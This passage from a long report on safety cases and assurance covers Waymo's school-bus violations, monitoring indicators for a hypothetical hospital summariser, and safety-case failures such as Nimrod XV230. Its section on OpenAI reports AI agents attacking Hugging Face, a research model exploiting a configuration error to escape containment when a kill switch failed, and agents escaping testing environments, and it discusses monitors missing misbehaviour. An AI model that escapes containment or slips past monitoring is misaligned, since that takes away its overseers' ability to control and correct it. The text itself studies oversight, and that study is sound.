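Waymo refused to suspend service, and the district could not force it to, but NHTSA had more power. On 24 November, the head of the regulator's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the requested times, had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The next day, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the company to supply video of each incident, explain how it had learned of each one, and give the number of times each car had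 encountered a stopped school bus. Failure to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the update, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News, and by mid-January the total was 24.

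A school district objected that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and Waymo fixed one cause with a software change that stopped cars from moving out of a bus's way. That change could not have prevented an incident on 12 January, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A team that records only the first cause it finds, instead of the objection itself, may close the objection too early.

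A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets by 9 March and that Waymo had paid each one on time. That is six more than the 19 violations counted in November, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.4. School holidays account for some of the fall, but the fix probably helped. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further violation on 25 March.

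On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Fewer than half of the incidents counted by the Austin school district occurred after that point, so NHTSA has probably counted many that the district did not. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this because NHTSA's total is confidential.

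Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and places without bus cameras may not issue citations. Still, at the original rate, even ten school weeks would have produced about 15 more violations in Austin alone. If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars now behave much better there than in autumn 2025.

### Consultation after the decision

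An organisation can ask people for their views after it has already decided, then cite their participation as a sign of support. Sherry Arnstein made this objection to American urban planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which classes consultation as tokenism when the people consulted have no power over the outcome. Suppose the hospital signs a five-year contract for its software and then invites patients to a workshop about the layout of the summaries. The patients may improve the layout, but their attendance is not evidence that they wanted the software.

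Cooperation in Austin carried a similar risk. In March 2026 a Waymo spokesperson said that the company would "continue to work with" the district. Waymo could say this while refusing the district's main request, and someone who read only the statement might not have known about the refusal.

One remedy is to require the hospital to publish its reasons for rejecting an objection. Other people can then judge those reasons and notice if they do not address the objection. But publishing reasons does not oblige anyone to change anything, and an organisation can write good reasons for a decision it made on other grounds.

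Objectors have more influence when they can block a decision. Austin ISD had video, dates and a specific demand, but it could not keep the cars off the road. A patients' representative who could delay the hospital's launch would get more attention than one who could only comment. But a representative with a veto might also stop a system that would help most patients, so the hospital could instead let the representative pause the launch while someone outside the project reviews the objection.

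An organisation can also publish how many objections it received and how many led to changes. These figures would expose a consultation that changed nothing, but they are easy to inflate. If the hospital accepted 40 suggestions about fonts and rejected the one objection about free text, it could report that 98% of objections had led to changes. It should list the most severe objections separately, with its decision on each.

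### Objections that conflict or reject the goal

Suppose the clinic doctors complain that the copied sentences make the summaries too long, while the dispensary pharmacist wants more detail. Part of this disagreement is factual. The team can test whether doctors miss more allergies in longer summaries. If they do, the pharmacist may change her mind.

A better design can sometimes satisfy conflicting requests. The people who report AI flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more information. The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

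If the conflict remains, the team should not decide it only by how many people are on each side. The doctors who save a minute outnumber the patients whose allergies are recorded as free text, but the patients could be seriously harmed. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings had a similar weakness, since many mildly pleased users could outweigh a few whose delusions the model encouraged. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that a single default cannot suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Letting users choose a personality would resolve some disagreements about style, but not disagreements about whether the model should validate a delusion, because the user who wants that may be the one it harms.

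Other objectors reject the goal itself. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim, made about the November update, that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Both sides could be right about the facts. Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Comparing its cars with human drivers would also require knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus. But even a very favourable comparison would not meet the district's demand for no violations.

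A patient might object to the hospital using AI on her letters, however accurate the summaries are. Lowering the omission rate would not answer her objection, and the safety team should not close it just because no claim in the case covers it. The team should pass it to the hospital's board, which can stop using the software or let patients opt out. If the board does neither, the record should show a disagreement about the goal rather than a residual doubt, because she has given no reason to think any claim in the case is false.

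## Monitoring in use and reopening the case

The hospital found out about free-text allergies because a patient mentioned her hives and a pharmacist opened the letter. The team cannot count on such luck, so it measures the software's performance every month and decides in advance which results would require it to reopen the case.

### Giving each claim an indicator

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires companies to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Philip Koopman led the standard's development. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measurement compared with a threshold to test a particular claim. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. Passengers care how smoothly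 a driverless taxi takes corners, but smoothness is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. If a company's safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for. The company has to look at the record of all its cars to tell whether incidents exceed that rate. According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 does not set acceptable levels of risk, so each company has to choose and defend its own thresholds.

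Indicators are better at revealing problems than at showing that there are none. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no problem, because no indicator catches every failure. They also distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading ones, which give early warning. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. A hospital that counted only allergic reactions, for example, would learn about a fault only after patients had been injured.

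An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore asks for a response, a deadline and a responsible person for every condition a team monitors. The hospital's indicators might look like this:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics run the version that the pharmacists tested | Early warning: a daily check of the software's fingerprint | Any mismatch | IT manager | Switch off the summaries within an hour |
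| The letters resemble the test sample | Early warning: share of letters on templates that nobody has tested | 2% in a week | Records manager | Doctors read those letters in full from the same day |
| Summaries omit a coded allergy in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 | Early warning: confirmed omissions | 28 in a month | Medication safety pharmacist | Doctors read every letter in full until the team finds the cause |
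| Doctors ask patients about allergies before they prescribe | Count of harm: patients who receive a drug despite a recorded allergy | One | Medical director | Investigate within a day and reconsider the doubt about footers |

The bottom row is there because the medical director accepted the doubt about allergies listed in footers, reasoning that doctors also ask patients about their allergies. Even one injured patient would be a reason to question that decision.

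### A month of letters

Suppose other hospitals in the region adopt version 4.3, the release that copies free-text allergies into the summary. Together the hospitals handle 20,000 letters a month that record a coded allergy. A checking program compares each letter with its summary, and a pharmacist confirms or dismisses each alert. The program finds 80% of omissions. It tends to miss omissions where the summary names the drug but doesn't say the patient is allergic to it.

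In the first month the pharmacists confirm 12 omissions. The best estimate of the true number is 12 / 0.8 = 15, which is 0.075% of the letters and below the limit of 0.1%.

However, 12 could be a lucky result. If omissions are independent and the program would find more than 19.4 in an average month, it would find 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time. Dividing 19.4 by 0.8 gives an upper bound of about 24 omissions, or 0.12%. The month's data therefore neither establish nor refute the claim. The bound would have been just below the limit with nine confirmed omissions, or with 12 in each of three consecutive months. As with the zero-failure bound, the true bound would be higher if omissions cluster on a few templates.

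These estimates depend on the 80% detection rate, which also needs evidence. If the team planted 50 omissions and the program found 40, its true detection rate could be as low as 68%. Twelve confirmed omissions would then imply about 18 real ones, and the upper bound on the omission rate would be 0.14%. Planting 500 omissions and finding 400 would raise the lowest plausible detection rate to 77%. The planted omissions also have to resemble real ones. Deleting whole allergy lines would probably make them too easy to find.

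When a monitor starts missing more errors, the software it checks can appear to improve. If an update cut the program's detection rate from 80% to 40%, the pharmacists would confirm about 6 omissions a month instead of 12, and the summaries would seem to have improved. The team should therefore plant new omissions every month to check the detection rate.

Repeated checking also produces false alarms. Software exactly at the limit would omit 20 allergies a month, and the program would find 16 on average. An alarm set at 24 would go off by chance in 3.7% of months, but the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 36%. Setting it at 28 reduces the yearly chance to about 5% but misses more real problems. If the software omitted allergies at twice the permitted rate, an alarm at 24 would go off in 94% of months, and an alarm at 28 in only 78%. The hospital could use both thresholds, starting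 an investigation at 24 and having doctors read every letter at 28.

Bad software can also have a good month by chance. Software exactly at the limit would produce nine or fewer confirmed omissions in about 4% of months, so the team cannot wait for such a month and cite only that one.

### Sudden faults and overloaded teams

Adding up all the evidence since launch can hide a sudden fault. Suppose the software summarises 4,000 letters without an omission, then omits three allergies in 100 letters in one day. A common way of estimating the overall rate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, gives 0.98 omissions per 1,000 letters. This is just within the limit, even though the rate that day was 30 per 1,000.

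*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a method that reacts faster. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the paper's example, software that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because the test data may be flawed. As a car drives in a simulator, belief rises gradually with each group of video frames without a violation, but a violation immediately turns some of the belief into disbelief.

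Herd and Heinemann chose a quick response over exact Bayesian updating, so their result is a warning signal rather than a probability that the hospital could compare with 1 in 1,000. The method also assumes that separate groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when they show the same roadworks.

Teams can also check how well their monitoring works. Ratiu and colleagues suggest looking for accidents that no earlier indicator predicted, and for new violations that arrive before staff have finished analysing the old ones. A company should also check whether the same violation recurs after a fix. By that test, Waymo's first school bus update in Austin was at least partly ineffective. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried these checks on a real fleet when they published.

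### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that a team keeps updating with evidence from use. Ratiu and colleagues credit the term to Denney, Pai and Habli (2015). *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea and proposes software that links the case's claims to safety performance indicators and partly automates revisions.

DNV's *AssuranceOps* builds these updates into engineers' existing routine for training and releasing models. The team revisits the case when the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives, and reassesses only the affected parts. DNV calls this practical and scalable, but illustrates it with a hypothetical ship in fog and gives no results from use. Lee and colleagues warn that live data could overwhelm a team, that software cannot easily restructure an argument when a model's behaviour changes,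 and that there are no common standards for doing so.

A team can start with something much simpler, a list of re-evaluation triggers and the evidence that each one affects.

| Trigger | Example | What the team can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier releases version 4.4 | The pharmacists' comparison report and the checking program's detection rate |
| New tool | The software gains access to patients' hospital records | The comparison report, and the claim's wording if summaries now include allergies from outside the letter |
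| New setting | A children's hospital joins the scheme | The sampling record |
| Capability jump | A developer finds that its model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks | Any argument that the model is too weak to cause such harm |
| Incident | A patient receives penicillin despite a recorded allergy | The assumption that doctors catch omissions by asking |

When the supplier releases version 4.4, the team marks the comparison report as evidence about version 4.3 only. The sub-claim about the omission rate then has no support for the new version. The top claim depends on that sub-claim, so the team marks it as unsupported too. Version 4.4 may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it meets the limit. The sampling record is still valid because it describes the letters rather than the software, so the team can use it to choose letters for the new test.

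Meanwhile the clinics keep using version 4.3, and version 4.4 summarises the same letters without showing the results to doctors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends this kind of trial, called a shadow deployment, and warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) similarly says robots should check a new capability before using it. A shadow trial can show how often version 4.4 omits an allergy, but not whether doctors would check its summaries less carefully.

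If the supplier installs version 4.4 remotely without telling anyone, the clinics are already using software the case does not cover. The daily fingerprint check detects the change, and the IT manager switches off the summaries until the supplier restores version 4.3 or the team finishes the new test.

### OpenAI's alerts, halts and pauses

OpenAI rewrote its monitoring rules after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and that its agents had worked together for months before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

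OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

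OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. When it concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might be capable of critical cyberattacks, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that capability threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

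On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected it, but the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, writes that an alert did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

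The guidelines that OpenAI published during the pause rely less on people responding in time. Bu reports that training must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, also triggers a plan to pause all the training it affects. These rules would not necessarily help if someone acknowledged an alert, wrongly dismissed it and let the training continue.

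OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that now stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do. If responding to a serious alert took all the time OpenAI allowed in August, the model could keep working for an hour before the halt began. OpenAI has since removed the human decision for some problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

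Companies should test their shutdown procedures before they need them. Goryachev, a blogger on AI governance, suggests asking who has the authority to stop an AI agent outside business hours and when somebody last tested the whole procedure. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break out of their containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new routes to the internet. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

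Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It argued that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument is only as reliable as Anthropic's monitoring, which missed Opus 4.6's intrusion in January.

The UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. A monitor that caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour may catch much less of its successor's, so developers have to measure the detection rate again for each new model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not proposed a specific pass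 mark.

### Waymo's driving record

Waymo has far more operating data than the hospital. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a lagging indicator, and Waymo calculated it itself, but the difference is large and the cars have driven enough miles for it to be measured.

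The same record is much weaker evidence about deaths. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would not show that Waymo's cars are much safer in this respect. The comparison is also imperfect because city streets differ from the average American road.

A low overall injury rate does not support every narrower claim about Waymo's cars. Several of them drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes. They still refute a claim that the cars reliably obey road closures.

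On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Ratiu and colleagues list this kind of restriction among the responses to a violated indicator, along with lower speeds and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. Such a restriction stops the driving that caused concern but allows trips for which the evidence is better. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, according to the car news site Carscoops, and one had no fix yet.

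### Planned changes to medical AI

Reopening a whole case for every update would be slow, so American law lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. A maker must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the maker does not need to apply again for changes that follow the plan.

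The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. It recommends that the maker describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that reads scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners if the retrained software still meets a stated accuracy on a fixed test. The plan would not cover using the software to look for a different disease.

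The hospital could make a similar agreement with its supplier. The supplier could add new letter templates without a full review if the software omitted no allergies in a set number of test letters, but it would need a new case before the software summarised letters in another language. The agreement depends on the test, and if the supplier trains several updates against the same letters, the software may learn to pass without getting better in the clinics.

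Monitoring does not replace this testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that monitoring is a necessary part of validation, but that most research on it describes separate safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and records that an auditor could use.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

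| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
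| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this to December 2027 or later |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. In New York, a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will also have to follow a written monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. This requirement is closer to the hospital's monthly check than a duty to report only serious incidents would be.

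The laws also use commitments that companies write themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into its reporting requirements. OpenAI wrote one framework to cover both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year and update it if a model's capabilities "change materially" or new integrations raise the risk. These are re-evaluation triggers, but a company that doesn't define a material change by some measurement can decide each time whether one has occurred.

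Regulators can also act after an incident. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. On 18 November California sued OpenAI, asking a court to order safeguards. The state says the company's AI agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

A reporting deadline cannot make up for poor monitoring. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has fewer incidents to report and can report them later. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have made the company look sooner.

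## Whether assurance cases make systems safer

The hospital's assurance case led its team to keep one letter template away from the software and to check a sample of summaries every month. These measures probably make its patients safer, but the hospital is a fictional example. Real safety cases can take skilled people years, time they could have spent looking for faults in other ways. Nobody has shown by a controlled comparison that writing a safety case prevents more accidents than other uses of the same effort. There is, however, a well-documented example of a safety case that failed.

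### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had written a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with a second company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the *London Review of Books*.

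The case missed serious fire risks from a hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification. Haddon-Cave concluded that a team working with proper skill and care would have found these risks and prevented the loss of XV230, according to his summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry contracted much of the work out to BAE and did little to review or challenge the result. The Independent reported Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ, the independent reviewer, had failed to read BAE's reports or check its work properly before signing it off.

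Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six principles). The new name did not catch on, and the ministry later rejected risk cases.

Critics have used the Nimrod accident as evidence against safety cases in general. Lecture slides hosted by CPS-VO, an American research network, state that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. The slides overstate the finding, since Haddon-Cave thought a good safety case would have saved the aircraft. But he already knew where the fire risks were when he judged that a careful team would have found them, and nobody can test that judgment.

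### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Researchers usually cite her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) for the objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous results as signs of safety. The team will probably succeed, because people can construct some argument for the safety of almost any system. A regulator who then reads the argument may start to think like the team.

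Leveson prefers that regulators require a specific process. In a 2014 message to a safety engineers' mailing list, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator.

In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace, which doesn't use safety cases, don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing &amp; Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that assessors approach the work the same way. These are the impressions of experienced people, who might not notice a bias they share.

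The Boeing 787 is better evidence that a required process can also fail. Its makers followed a certification plan that the Federal Aviation Administration had approved. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, scanned each one for defects, but investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to reveal them. The official safety assessment estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed in the first 52,000 hours.

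### Safety work that cannot deliver bad news

Rae and Alexander (2017) use the battery scans as one example in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*. They call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. A scanner that cannot detect a defect gives the same result for batteries with and without it, so GS Yuasa could have scanned a million batteries without learning anything about such defects.

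People can also explain away bad news. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the cement for its well failed three laboratory stability tests, and staff blamed the tests. When pressure rose during a later test on the rig, the crew attributed it to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make such blindness more likely:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
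- They care more about complying with a procedure than about safety.
- They count a safety check as successful if it finds nothing.
- Managers want certainty and an end to the matter.
- The analysts lack the skills, information or methods to find the problem.
- The analysts work apart from the people who design or operate the system.
- There is no time or money to fix whatever they find.

The Nimrod met at least the first two. Its safety case was also written when the aircraft was already in service, so any problems it found would have been expensive to fix.

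These conditions are hypotheses. Rae and Alexander chose the four accidents they studied because mistaken beliefs about safety had played a part in them. They acknowledge that the same conditions are common in organisations working on safety-critical systems. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much each condition raises the risk. The four studies also mostly concern tests, inspections and risk assessments, so they describe a weakness of safety work in general, including safety cases.

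### Fallacies in published cases

A safety case at least states its reasoning so that others can check it. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked the reasoning in three real cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the researchers independently read each case, marked reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Fallacies found by reviewer A | By reviewer B | On the final list |
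|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Some of the faults could matter in practice. The third case contained an argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. In the first case, three of the four reasons for thinking the flight crew training was well designed were only that somebody had specified parts of it.

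Going by the totals, only 8 of the 45 fallacies were caught by both reviewers. This exaggerates their disagreement, because one of them stopped marking a fault that kept recurring. Even so, an organisation that relies on one reviewer will probably miss many fallacies.

The study is small, and two of the three cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments rather than the systems, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. They developed a list of 33 fallacies to help reviewers, but did not test whether reviewers who use it find more faults.

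Supporters of safety cases largely accept the problem of bias. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They recommend the method they proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which uses defeaters, counter-cases and deductive steps. That method would not have allowed the step about flight crew training. This is a sensible answer to Leveson, but a team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can still fill in a list of defeaters carelessly.

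### What is known about accidents

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". The admission is notable because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed Goal Structuring Notation. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider the concern about confirmation bias credible.

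The main study they found was by David Rinehart and colleagues, for NASA in 2017. It collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, for example that they allocate responsibility better and are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. The evidence came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Many practitioners are positive about safety cases, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work, because the people who wrote the Nimrod's flawed safety case might have been positive too. Habli and colleagues class reports on successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes.

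Accident statistics should be more informative. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that one of Leveson's central statements lacks support and that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not bear it out. But safety cases were only one of many changes there after Piper Alpha, so they may deserve only some of the credit for any fall in accidents.

A proper comparison would need a very large amount of operating data. Suppose a type of system has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with safety cases and another 47,000 without.

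Habli and colleagues therefore suggest studying the intermediate steps as well. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would use interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety events over five years. One plausible hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes little difference to the safety of wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but reduces accidents with software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If that is right, safety cases should help most with AI. As of 2020, the study was still a proposal, and Habli and colleagues were unsure that industry would pay for it.

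### How frontier AI cases depart from established practice

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Influential proposals for frontier AI, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, justify safety cases by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if AI developers leave out what those industries do.

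Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI usually start too late. Engineers in established industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, while most cases for frontier AI concern a finished model that somebody wants to release. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the argument. A developer who first asks about safety at release can add safeguards or delay the launch, but can't change the data the model was trained on.

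Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. One influential framework deals only with catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If training gives a model a slightly wrong goal, it is unclear whether this counts as a hazard immediately or only when the model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An ordinary hazard log would record it from the start, along with who is responsible for dealing with it.

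They warn that cases written this way could become the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

The criticism about timing is persuasive, though developers have begun to respond to it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A late safety case can also influence the next model. Anthropic's pilot report, for example, supported changes to the company's training methods.

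The appeal to established practice is weaker because the evidence for safety cases is weak, according to another paper that Habli, a co-author of this one, also co-wrote. Following the older industries more closely would therefore not give AI developers a proven method. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a diagram covering deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge, but they have not tested whether the approach leads to safer decisions.

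In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby identify three ways in which AI assurance may go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques or fail to communicate its claims. They think the first is easy to overlook. According to them, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from wrong requirements, and none has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its specification. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. An AI model could similarly pass every test for a list of catastrophes and still do a small amount of harm to millions of people.

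Bloomfield and Rushby criticise developers for mostly testing a model from outside and then adjusting the same model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, and recommend a separate, simpler guard that checks the model's behaviour. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the aim should be "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". OpenAI has since added monitors and automatic halts outside its models, so their criticism of developers is partly out of date, although some of those monitors are themselves AI models.

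### The value of a case that outsiders can attack

Even a partial safety case may be worth publishing, because other people can then find its mistakes. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could look for counterexamples only because DeepMind had stated that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They would have had much less to criticise if DeepMind had published only test scores and a verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the engineering of critical systems developed through open and diverse discussion, and they quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who said the virtue of a logical proof is "that it suggests doubts".

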